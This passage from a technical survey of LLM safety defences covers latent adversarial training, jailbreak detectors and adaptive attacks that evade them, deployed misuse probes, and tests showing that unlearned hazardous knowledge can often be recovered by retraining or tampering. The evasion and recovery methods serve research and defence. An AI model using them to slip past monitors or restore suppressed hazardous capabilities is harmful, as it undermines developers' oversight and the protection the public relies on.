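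Simko and colleagues removed parts of the loss in turn to find out which ones matter. Without the terms that group harmful activations together and separate them from harmless ones, the model performed about as well as RR. Restoring the grouping term improved it. Restoring the separation term as well gave results comparable overall to grouping alone, but better on suffix attacks and worse on attacks on input vectors. The explicit comparison between harmful and harmless text, which most distinguishes the method from RepBend, therefore added less than the grouping and the margin.

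The researchers also tested whether the trained change carries over to unfamiliar forms of the same content. They translated 159 harmful examples into five languages and randomly changed the capitalisation, then measured how far training had moved the representation of each altered version relative to the original. A ratio of 1 means both moved equally far. The lowest ratio for each example averaged 0.63 for RR, 0.70 for RepBend and 0.80 for the triplet models. These results are relevant to RR's premise that a trained change will carry over to new attacks, although a large displacement doesn't guarantee a safe answer.

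These gains required more computation. Training with generated examples took up to 12 hours on one high-end GPU, compared with 20 minutes for RR. The Mistral version also remained easier to attack than the Llama version.

### Latent adversarial training

The idea of generating harmful activations during training comes from latent adversarial training (LAT). LAT searches for changes to the model's activations that make it misbehave, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses attack prompts. Any jailbreak has to change the activations to succeed, so training against such changes might protect against prompts that nobody has written yet.

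Split the model into an early part f, which turns a prompt x into activations, and a later part g, which turns activations into an output. If y is the desired answer and L the loss on that answer, the objective is

min over θ of the sum over examples of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)],

where θ stands for the model's weights, δ is the disturbance and ε limits its length. The inner step looks for the disturbance that most disrupts the desired answer. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model gives this answer anyway.

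*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gave the inner step a more specific goal. Making a refusal unlikely could just make the model incoherent, so the inner step instead searches for the disturbance δ that makes a particular harmful answer ỹ to a harmful request most likely, by minimising L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ).

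1. Start with a small δ at each token of the prompt, and calculate how changing it would affect the probability of the harmful answer.
2. Move δ in the direction that makes this answer more likely. If δ becomes longer than ε, shorten it to length ε. With a limit of 5, (6, 8) becomes (3, 4).
3. Repeat these steps, then hold δ fixed.
4. Adjust the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely while δ is in place.
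5. Train on ordinary conversations as well, or penalise changes in the model's predictions on them.

The method disturbs four evenly spaced layers and limits the size of the disturbance at each one separately. If the limit, ε, is too small, the disturbance represents only mild attacks. If it is too large, there may be no weights that can restore a sensible answer. Finding a suitable value took trial and error.

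RR specifies how the activations should change on harmful text, while LAT trains only for the right output and allows any activations that produce it. A model trained with LAT therefore learns to refuse in words, and the training does not push it towards gibberish.

On Llama 3 8B, refusal training alone lowered the success rate of prefilling attacks from 48.8% to 13.5%. Adding both LAT and adversarial training on the input vectors lowered it to 6.8%. The success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, rose from 8.9% to 14.3% with refusal training alone but fell to 3.3% with all three methods. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Because LAT and the input-vector training were added together, these results don't show how much LAT contributed by itself.

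On Llama 2 7B, the combination matched or beat R2D2, which trains against GCG suffixes, on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. Searching through activations takes less computation because activations vary continuously, whereas a suffix search must try discrete tokens. The researchers still found jailbreaks by hand, including one that presented the request as curiosity about a history lesson.

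LAT has a clearer advantage when the defender doesn't know what to search for. The researchers tried to remove backdoors from five models without knowing the trigger phrases. For one model, a separate scoring model rated answers to prompts with the trigger at −8.7 after standard preference training and 2.7 after the same training with LAT. Without the trigger, the scores were 4.4 and 4.3.

Sheshadri and colleagues also combined LAT with RMU, disturbing the activations just before the layer where RMU applies its loss. This lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 28.4% to 24.4%, and MMLU accuracy by 1.2 points. After they retrained the models repeatedly on two forget-set examples, biology accuracy reached 50.3% with RMU and 43.0% with the combination. The uncertainty on these figures is about as large as the difference between them.

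Simko and colleagues later applied the same idea by using generated examples in their triplet training, with mixed results. As measured by StrongREJECT, the examples cut the success of input-vector attacks from 12.2% to 4.9% but raised the success of the suffix attack from zero to 2.5%.

### Detectors under attack

The harmfulness probes in the original circuit-breaker experiments offered much of RR's protection, but only against attackers who did not try to evade them. JBShield, a more elaborate detector, shows how much such attempts can matter. It measures a "toxic" signal, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a "jailbreak" signal, which separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. It reads each signal from the prompt's last token at a single layer, and flags the prompt only if both are high. Its developers reported an ASR of 0% on Llama 3 8B, even against suffixes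 optimised to alter the two signals.

In *Revisiting JBShield* (May 2026), Derya and Sunar designed an automated attack that accounts for both the detector and the model's own refusals. Its attack success rate (ASR) averaged 46.2% across five main settings and reached 53.4% in the strongest. When they recalibrated the detector with different numbers of examples, the ASR ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%. JBShield can also edit the activations of prompts it flags, and with this mode on, the ASR reached 30.7% in the main settings.

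These rates appear to leave out requests for which the search found no candidate suffix. In the strongest setting, the search found candidates for 88 of 100 requests, and 53.4% corresponds to 47 successes out of 88. The attack therefore still worked on about 47% of all requests.

The detector's weakness is that it requires both signals. The jailbreak signal stayed high for every suffix, but the toxic signal almost never crossed its threshold, so the detector let the prompts through.

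Derya and Sunar's replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), reads more of the model and combines the readings into one score. It computes the cosine similarity between the activation and a refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, giving a list of 15 numbers, f. It then measures how unusual this list is compared with ordinary prompts, using the Mahalanobis distance

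D(f) = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

where μ is the average list for a group of prompts and Σ describes how the 15 numbers vary together. For a single number, this is simply the distance from the average in standard deviations. RTV calculates D for a group of harmless prompts and a group of plain harmful ones, and flags a prompt that is far from both. Plain harmful requests therefore pass, and the model has to refuse them itself.

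RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield when its threshold was set to flag 5% of normal prompts, and 81% when it was set to flag 1%. RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks, whereas JBShield needs 30 from each type of attack and requires the attack type to be known. This makes RTV weaker on some familiar attacks. It detected 58% of PAIR prompts and 72% of AutoDAN prompts, compared with 77% and 97% for JBShield.

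Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. They attribute the difficulty to a conflict between the attacker's two aims, because weakening the model's refusal changes the same similarities that must look normal to avoid detection.

This is a plausible reason for RTV to be harder to evade, but the 7% is tentative. JBShield's own adaptive test gave 0%, and someone later designed a more successful attack. So far RTV has been attacked only in its own paper, on one model. Those tests didn't include attacks on the input vectors, although such attacks had defeated Mahalanobis detectors that read raw activations.

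*NeuroArmor* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) reads a model's activations to decide when to edit them. It compares each prompt's activation at the last token with those of three safe variants on the same topic, such as a request to analyse the risks or suggest a lawful alternative. If the difference is too large, it edits the prompt's activation to steer the model towards either a refusal or a helpful, harmless interpretation of the request.

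On Llama 3 8B, NeuroArmor cut the share of jailbreak prompts that got an unblocked response from 41.6% to 1.6%. Not all unblocked responses are harmful, and harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 25.7% to 0.9%. On a test set chosen to provoke mistakes, NeuroArmor also reduced the share of harmless requests blocked from 30.3% to 22.1%. Llama Guard 3, a separate text classifier, blocked only 9.6% of these harmless requests but let through 26.6% of the jailbreaks.

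Choosing when to intervene was essential, because editing every prompt blocked every harmless request as well as all the jailbreaks. The system may be less effective against new kinds of attack, since its stored safe variants came from the same jailbreak collection as the test prompts and it also uses keyword rules. Lin and colleagues report that attacks designed around the detector regained some success.

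### Probes in deployed systems

A company serving millions of users has to consider cost and false alarms as well as robustness. A probe adds little to the cost of running a model because it uses activations the model already computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the misuse probes Google has deployed in Gemini. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best probes were nearly as accurate as a language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

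Probes can miss harmful requests in long prompts, a problem that most laboratory tests don't cover. A user can paste in a million tokens of computer code with one harmful request in it. If a probe averages its score over all tokens, the request barely changes the result. For example, if 100 tokens score 10 and the other 999,900 score −1, the average is about −0.999. Kramár and colleagues instead take a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and use the highest result, which in this example is 10.

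They trained these probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The table compares the chosen design with two older ones and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the rewritten attacks by hiding each harmful request in a story.

| Classifier | Harmless short prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
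|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.1% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 0.3% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Chosen probe, highest window | 0.7% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The new design largely solved the problem with long prompts, but it still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and two-fifths of the rewritten ones. The rewriting took a single attempt without feedback from the probe, so a persistent attacker could probably do better. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. These probes also monitor only the user's input, so they lack the repeated checks during an answer that the harmfulness probes relied on.

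Some of the misses occur because the researchers chose a threshold that limits false alarms. Since attacks are rare, they gave false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would flag 7,000 of every million harmless requests, which could far outnumber the real attacks.

A cascade reduces this problem by using the probe for clear cases and sending uncertain ones to a language model. When 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

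*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a similar benefit for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers trained a linear probe on activations from all the model's layers and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe was nearly as robust as separate classifiers built from smaller language models, and they suggest that such probes could be the first stage of a cascade.

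The mistakes of the probe and a separate classifier also overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if they missed the same attacks. However, an attacker who can test prompts against the whole system can search for ones that both detectors miss.

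## Does unlearning remove the knowledge or hide it?

Most unlearning methods hide knowledge rather than remove it. After RMU or circuit-breaker training, a model can score close to guessing on questions about hazardous biology, but researchers have recovered most of the lost accuracy with methods that could not have taught the model the missing facts. It is much harder to raise a model that never saw the hazardous texts to the same accuracy.

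### What "removed" can mean

The claim that a model has unlearned a subject may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own test: the model doesn't answer questions on the subject, nobody can read the answers from its activations, or its weights no longer contain the knowledge.

Benchmarks such as WMDP test whether the model answers, and jailbreaks test whether someone can make it answer. A good result covers only the prompts the researchers tried. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, observes that researchers using methods that change the weights generally treat poor answers to held-out questions as sufficient evidence that the knowledge is gone.

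Probes test whether an answer is present in the model's activations. The logit lens also tests this, by converting the activations at each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. Either tool can find an answer that the model represents internally but doesn't write.

Methods that read activations cannot show what the weights contain, because activations reflect only what the model computes for a particular input. If MLP modules store facts as keys and values, training that disrupts a module's input can stop it from matching the right key. The fact then never appears in the activations, but it is still in the module's weights. Testing for such hidden knowledge requires changing the model and seeing whether the knowledge comes back.

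### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A relearning attack trains the model further on the unlearned subject, which makes the results hard to interpret. If the model can then answer questions about the subject, the training may have uncovered old knowledge or taught it again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test that separates these explanations.

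They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should not depend on which year is correct. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards. Removal then means

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition suits only facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

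Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate whether it is high or low.

1. Collect facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out.
2. Divide them at random into a group T for retraining and a group V for testing.
3. Unlearn both groups.
4. Retrain the model on T alone.
5. Test it on V.

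Learning Pac-Man's release date doesn't help a model work out the date of a Spanish coronation. If the model can give the coronation date after retraining on T, it must have kept that fact through unlearning.

Deeb and Roger applied this test mainly to Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions with near-duplicates removed. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference (which makes the forget texts less probable while preserving performance on the retain texts), and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't succeed just by disrupting one format.

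All three methods left most of the knowledge in place. Among versions that kept at least 95% of their accuracy on retained subjects, accuracy on V after retraining was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This ratio is not adjusted for guessing, so it slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered. For example, if the original model scored 60%, a ratio of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 52.8%. Counting only points above the 25% expected from guessing, it would have recovered 27.8 out of 35, or 79%.

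Deeb and Roger also ran RMU on the dates so aggressively that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%. Retraining still brought the dates back, so the need to protect other subjects doesn't explain the failure.

Failure to recover the facts would be weaker evidence, because a method might hide each fact separately, so that uncovering T would do nothing for V. To check whether the test can detect this kind of hiding, the researchers built a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it the birth years of invented people by training only the first half of its layers, then hid some of those years by training only the second half. Accuracy on the hidden years fell to 35%, and retraining on T brought it back to 83%. A model that had never learned any of the birth years reached only 31.2% after the same retraining, so the recovery did not come from clues in the other facts.

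The birth years gave a different result when Deeb and Roger taught and unlearned them in the ordinary way. The recovery ratio stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for gradient difference and wrong-answer training. Guessing would give a ratio of about 25% for a model that originally knew nearly all the answers, so these two methods may have removed most of the information. Knowledge from recent fine-tuning could be shallower and easier to erase than knowledge from the original training. If so, benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts, as TOFU does, make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for real hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger had only one dataset of fine-tuned facts.

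### RMU with access to the weights

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested the released RMU version of Zephyr-7B. RMU had worked by the first two standards. The model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was 29.9%, compared with 64.4% for the original, and the logit lens reached only 31.8% at its best layer, compared with 66.2% in the original.

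With access to the model's weights and activations, however, the researchers raised its accuracy to as high as 64.7%, slightly above the original. All their methods either left the weights unchanged or retrained the model on very little or unrelated text, so the knowledge must have come from the model itself.

The layers involved help explain how RMU can pass the activation test but fail this one. In the original Zephyr-7B, correct answers first became readable with the logit lens at around layer 19. RMU disrupts the activations well before that layer, but in Dang and colleagues' setup it changes the weights of only three layers, so any facts stored in the other layers must still be there.

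Łucki and colleagues also trained one version of Zephyr to refuse questions on the same subjects and another to unlearn those subjects by NPO. The methods that restored the RMU model's accuracy to at most 64.7% brought the refusing model to at most 57.3% and the NPO model to at most 47.4%, although NPO had lowered MMLU accuracy by six points. With more retraining, all three recovered completely. RMU was therefore no harder for someone with the weights to undo than ordinary refusal training, which it was supposed to improve on.

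Łucki and colleagues found adversarial text that raised the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9%, even though RMU hinders automated searches for such text. People without the weights can use this text in a prompt, although finding it required access to the model's internals.

These percentages probably overstate how much practical help an attacker would get. The text that worked best on multiple-choice questions did not always restore the model's ability to write coherently. When the model could converse again, its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

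### Circuit breakers and other methods

Other unlearning methods are like RMU in this respect. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B, then attacked the resulting models in 11 ways. Five attacks used only text. The other six, which the researchers call tampering, altered the model's weights or internal vectors. One of the eight unlearning methods was Representation Rerouting (RR), trained here on biology papers rather than harmful answers.

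The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the original model and five of the methods. TAR is a method built to resist retraining.

| Method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 60% | 7.1 |
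| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |

Che and colleagues also combined forgetting and general performance into one score, where 1 means that the model does no better than guessing on biology and loses nothing elsewhere. RR scored highest, at 0.96. The best text attack gained only two points on biology, so the RR model seemed to know almost nothing about the subject to anyone who could only prompt it. Tampering with the model brought back 40 points, nearly everything it had lost.

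Adding latent adversarial training to RMU made no clear difference to its resistance to tampering. Tampering raised accuracy by 31 points with RMU alone and by 32 points with the added training. TAR was the only method that kept accuracy below 50% under every attack, but its MT-Bench score shows that the model could hardly write.

Che and colleagues needed at most 16 steps of further training to undo each unlearning method that had preserved the model's general abilities. That seems too little training to teach a subject from scratch, but some of the training text was about hazardous biology. A firm conclusion would require knowing how quickly a model that never had this knowledge would learn it from the same text.

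### Ordinary conversation

Hidden knowledge can also come back without a deliberate attack. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) asked unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B and Zephyr-7B hazardous biology questions and responded to the answers as an ordinary user might.

In one test, researchers told the model when its answer was wrong, removed that option and asked again. Random guessing among the remaining three options would score 33%. Llama scored 60% after NPO and 68% after gradient ascent, an older method that makes the texts to be forgotten less probable. Both versions had scored about 25% on the first attempt, so they retained a good deal of knowledge that their first answers did not show.

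After RMU, Llama scored only 37% on the second attempt. Pan and Wang attribute this to rigidity rather than deeper forgetting. When they told the RMU model it was wrong but left all four options available, it changed its answer only 18% of the time. The original model almost always changed its answer.

The comparison puts the other methods at a disadvantage because their models had been badly damaged. Those models' MMLU accuracy was between 23% and 30%, against 55% to 57% for the originals, while the RMU models lost only one or two points. The experiment shows that a model can score at chance and still have the knowledge, but it is weaker evidence of how a well-tuned version of NPO would behave.

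Pan and Wang found a different problem with RMU. They held a conversation made up of hazardous biology questions with models treated with RMU, then tested them on MMLU. Llama's accuracy fell from 55.2% to 23.0% and Zephyr's from 54.3% to 25.3%. After a conversation about sociology, Llama scored 60.9%. A student who asked about a dangerous virus and then about history might therefore get useless answers to both. Lacking knowledge of viruses would not make a model worse at history, so this is further evidence that RMU disrupts the model when a hazardous subject comes up.

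### Models that never learned

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, studied how models behave when they really lack knowledge. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using all the data for one model and filtering out documents related to hazardous biology for the others.

A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from WMDP's forget set, and any document containing at least two of them counted as suspect. These made up 8.4% of the web documents in the main training stage and 9.4% of the documents in a shorter final stage, which had more scientific material. The strong filter removed all suspect documents. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it kept suspect documents that a small classifier classified as harmless, so it removed only 5% of that stage's documents. Filtering took less than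 1% of the computation used to train the model.

A model can get 46% of WMDP's biology questions right by always choosing the longest option, so the benchmark needed changes before it could show whether a model lacked the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. In a second test, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others.

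| Training data | Multiple choice, without the 405 questions | Answers rated separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models scored close to chance when they rated each answer separately, and they lost little general knowledge. They still scored about 10 points above chance on the multiple-choice test, perhaps by using remaining shortcuts or general knowledge of biology.

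The filtered models scored about 40% on the full set of WMDP biology questions. A model that lacked only the hazardous knowledge could still use shortcuts and ordinary biology to answer some of them, so a score of 25% after unlearning may be a worse sign than it looks. Llama 3 8B, which is stronger than the filtered models, scored 26% after RMU or RR, which suggests that it had lost the ability to handle such questions at all.

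The shortcuts may also have inflated the recovery in Deeb and Roger's WMDP test, because retraining on multiple-choice questions could teach a model to exploit them. But they can't explain the recovery of historical dates, where every option is a year with the same number of digits.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the hazardous texts. They report that the models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as defences added after training. This result is the missing baseline for relearning attacks. If a model that never learned the subject still lags after thousands of steps, a model that recovers within 16 steps almost certainly had the knowledge already. The gap is very large, though the exact ratio means little because the models differ in size and design.

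Training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which has little to do with hazardous biology, gives even clearer evidence. It left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, whether circuit breaking was used alone or with latent adversarial training. The text could not have taught the circuit-broken models the answers, so they must have kept them.

The two versions of circuit breaking performed about equally overall, although the combination tended to resist some text attacks better. Both were competitive with filtering as long as nobody retrained the model.

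Circuit breaking also helps against someone who pastes a hazardous paper into the prompt and asks about it, whereas filtering does not. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using the abstract, presumably because it disrupts activations on hazardous text whether the facts come from the prompt or the weights. Combining filtering with circuit breaking also improved resistance to prompts containing worked examples and to attacks on the model's internal vectors. But no defence they tested, alone or in combination, withstood further training together with a hazardous passage in the prompt.

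This is less serious if the passage already contains the answer, because an attacker who has the passage gains less from the model than if the model supplied the answer itself. The model could still help by explaining the passage or combining it with other documents, which multiple-choice questions on a single abstract don't measure.

There are other reasons for caution about filtering. The unfiltered model scored well below comparable open models on the reduced multiple-choice test, with 43% against 65% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. The filter's terms also came from the collection that includes the papers behind WMDP's questions, so the filter suited the test unusually well. And 10,000 steps is not much training for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data could be harder to obtain,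 however, since creating WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000.

Filtering training data doesn't replace circuit breakers for harms that need little specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on data without toxic and harmful text. Filtering made the model only slightly harder to make harmful by retraining and considerably easier to jailbreak with examples in the prompt, while circuit breaking helped. Their explanation is that facts about a pathogen come from a few documents, while a willingness to write abuse or comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact.

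### When the developer keeps the weights

Most of this evidence comes from attacks by people who can alter the model. A company that offers its model only through a chat window or API might reasonably reply that it doesn't need to remove knowledge nobody can reach. RMU's original threat model covered only people without access to the weights, as Łucki and colleagues acknowledge. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only making information hard enough to obtain. The RR model's two-point rise under text attacks is a good result by that standard.

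It is hard to know whether the knowledge is really inaccessible. Deeb and Roger note that people had already jailbroken an RMU model by hand after it had resisted many automated attacks.

Tampering can help a developer estimate this risk even if outsiders will never have the weights. Che and colleagues compared text attacks with further training on 65 models, which included several versions from each unlearning method. The more effective of two kinds of further training recovered at least as much as the best text attack on 64 of them. This was still true of 60 after the UK's AI Security Institute contributed private text attacks. The 11 attacks also tended to succeed on the same models, with three principal components accounting for 89% of the variation in their results. The amount recovered by further training is therefore a cautious estimate of what future prompts might extract. For the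 RR model, that estimate is 66%, far above the 28% from the best text attack. Prompts may never extract that much, but a developer who relied on the lower figure would be assuming that nobody will find better ones.

Keeping the weights private also doesn't always prevent retraining. Some companies let customers fine-tune models through an API, and someone may steal the weights. The company may also undo the protection by accident, since training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. A developer that relies on suppression should therefore repeat its tests after every update, including updates unrelated to safety.

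With those precautions, suppression is a reasonable layer of defence for a closed model, especially alongside monitoring. It offers very little once the weights are public. Filtering the training data suits public models better, but it has to happen before training. The *Deep Ignorance* models are far smaller than leading commercial systems, and their computing contract still came to $476,000. For a developer with a finished model, suppression may be the only affordable option.

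## Can unlearning be made harder to reverse?

Some newer methods resist retraining much better than RMU and RR. In one comparison, retraining brought a model treated with RMU back to 54.6% on cybersecurity questions, close to its original 57.6%, while a model treated with two newer techniques reached only 31.6%. These techniques are designed to change what is specific to each hazardous fact while preserving what it shares with harmless ones. Another approach, training a fresh model to copy the unlearned model's outputs, works well for small models but takes far more computation.

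### Damage that retraining can repair

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that unlearning is easy to reverse because much of what it damages is not specific to the target fact. A model can become less likely to name Paris as the capital of France by losing that fact, the concept of a capital, or the habit of following "is" with an answer. Training causes all of these losses, most of which affect other facts too.

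To estimate how much unlearning one fact would damage others, they compared the weight changes that different facts would cause in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" would weaken "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it weakens the France fact. For more distant facts, such as what salt contains, the figure was about 10%. These percentages are predictions based on the cosine similarity between weight changes, not measurements of actual damage.

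The overlap comes from the way training computes a weight change. Let a be the activation entering an MLP module and g the gradient at its output, which gives the direction in which changing the output would raise the loss. For one token, training changes the module's weights by

ΔW = −η g aᵀ,

where η is the step size. If another fact produces the activation b, the module's output for that fact changes by −η(a·b)g. The damage to the second fact is therefore proportional to the dot product of the two activations.

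Suppose the French fact gives a = (10, 1, 0) and the Spanish fact gives b = (10, 0, 1), where the first coordinate represents what questions about capitals have in common. Then a·a is 101 and a·b is 100, so the update changes the output for Spain almost as much as for France.

This would also explain why retraining on some facts brings back others. Even if an attacker's texts don't contain the unlearned facts, they use the same general representations. Retraining repairs those representations, which brings back every fact that depends on them.

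Sondej and Yang ran 50 variants of their method on Llama 3.1 8B and then retrained each model on other facts. In each run, they noted when the loss on the retain texts rose by 0.1%. Retraining reversed much of the forgetting that happened after this point, but it didn't raise accuracy above what it had been at this point. Deeb and Roger allowed a 5% loss on retained material, which may be why so little of their unlearning lasted.

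The threshold is tentative. The researchers found it by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held across 50 runs, all of which used some version of the new method. Stopping early is also not enough to make other methods robust. When the researchers stopped circuit breakers and gradient difference at 0.1%, accuracy had fallen by at most one point, so there was hardly any unlearning to reverse.

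### Removing what the facts share

Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) filters out the part of the representations that many of the texts share before computing the weight change, on the assumption that this part is irrelevant to any particular fact.

1. Run the model on the forget texts. For each token and each MLP module to be trained, record the incoming activation a and the gradient g.
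2. Compute the average activation and the first 24 principal components of the activations. Do the same for the gradients, with 36 components.
3. Subtract the part of each activation that lies along the average, then the parts that lie along the components. Treat each gradient in the same way.
4. Multiply what remains of each activation by what remains of its gradient, and add up the results to get the update.
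5. Train on some retain texts if needed. Repeat the process, recomputing the components after each pass through the forget texts.

In the example, removing the first coordinate from a leaves (0, 1, 0). Its dot product with b is 0, so the update no longer affects the Spanish fact. Its dot product with the French activation falls from 101 to 1, so the update also has less effect on the intended fact. Sondej and Yang compensate by scaling every update to a fixed size.

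CIR can filter the update from any unlearning loss. Losses on the output stopped the model from producing the hazardous answers, but it could still recognise them in multiple-choice questions. Losses on activations prevented both, so the researchers started from the RR loss, which penalises the cosine similarity between new and original activations, and changed it in two ways.

They replaced cosine similarity with the dot product, because a model can lower the cosine by adding a large vector at a right angle to the original activation. For example, adding 10 times (0.8, −0.6) to (3, 4) gives (11, −2), which lowers the cosine similarity from 1 to about 0.45 but leaves the dot product at 25. Lowering the dot product requires reducing the part of the activation that lies along the original. In their tests, the cosine loss tended to make activations longer, as Zou and colleagues had seen in circuit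 breakers, and did much more damage than the dot-product loss for the same amount of unlearning.

They also applied the loss to the output of each MLP module before it enters the residual stream, since MLP modules seem to store most factual knowledge. If m is a module's original output, m′ its current output and n the average length of its original outputs, the MLP breaking loss is

max(0, m′·m)/n².

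Dividing by n² stops the later layers, whose outputs are longer, from dominating the total. The loss worked best in layers 6 to 12 of the model's 32.

One experiment shows how much each change contributes. With the circuit-breaker loss alone, accuracy on cybersecurity questions was 57.2% after retraining. Filtering the updates with CIR lowered it to 43.7%, and switching to the MLP breaking loss lowered it further, to 37.4%. The filtering accounted for about two-thirds of the total reduction.

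For the main comparison, the researchers chose 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. The forget set contained three short sentences stating the answer to each question. They report that CIR reduced post-retraining accuracy 80 times as much as the best baseline did in biology, and 30 times as much in cybersecurity. Unlearning took about five minutes on one GPU.

They also say that CIR disrupted general performance 30 times less, but this follows from their stopping rule. They stopped CIR when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, and the baselines when it had risen by 3%. The higher limit gave the baselines a chance to unlearn something.

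### Aiming at minor components

CIR's explanation predicts that retraining should reverse some changes in a model's activations more easily than others. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested this by following the MLP outputs of Llama 3.1 8B through unlearning and retraining. They made three observations:

- A few principal components, which they call dominant, account for most of the variation in the outputs. The remaining minor components each account for very little.
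- Unlearning mostly changes the outputs along the dominant components.
- Retraining often reverses more than 90% of the change along the dominant components, and much less along the minor ones.

They derive an approximate formula for the share of the change that retraining reverses along a given component:

1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose c is 0.01 and the attacker trains for 100 steps, so that cT is 1. A component with a variance of 3 then recovers 1 − exp(−3), or 95%, while one with a variance of 0.03 recovers 1 − exp(−0.03), or about 3%.

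By this formula, an attacker would still succeed by training for 100 times as many steps, which would bring the second component to 95% too. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that this shouldn't happen, because minor components mostly reflect details of individual texts, so the gradients from different texts point in different directions and largely cancel. Training on related facts then can't reconstruct the missing ones, however long it continues.

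The mathematics makes the simplifying assumptions that the weights change little enough for the activations to respond linearly, and that the attacker's texts vary along the same components as the forget set. It also treats RMU's target as small compared with the variation in the activations, although RMU usually works only when the target is longer than the original activations. The theory therefore fits RMU poorly, but the researchers did observe the same pattern in RMU models.

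Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the loss. Let P(h) be the activation h without the part that lies along the average or the top principal components of the original model. The RMU loss then becomes

‖P(h) − cu‖²,

where cu is RMU's random target, and the MLP breaking loss becomes

max(0, P(m′)·P(m))/‖P(m)‖².

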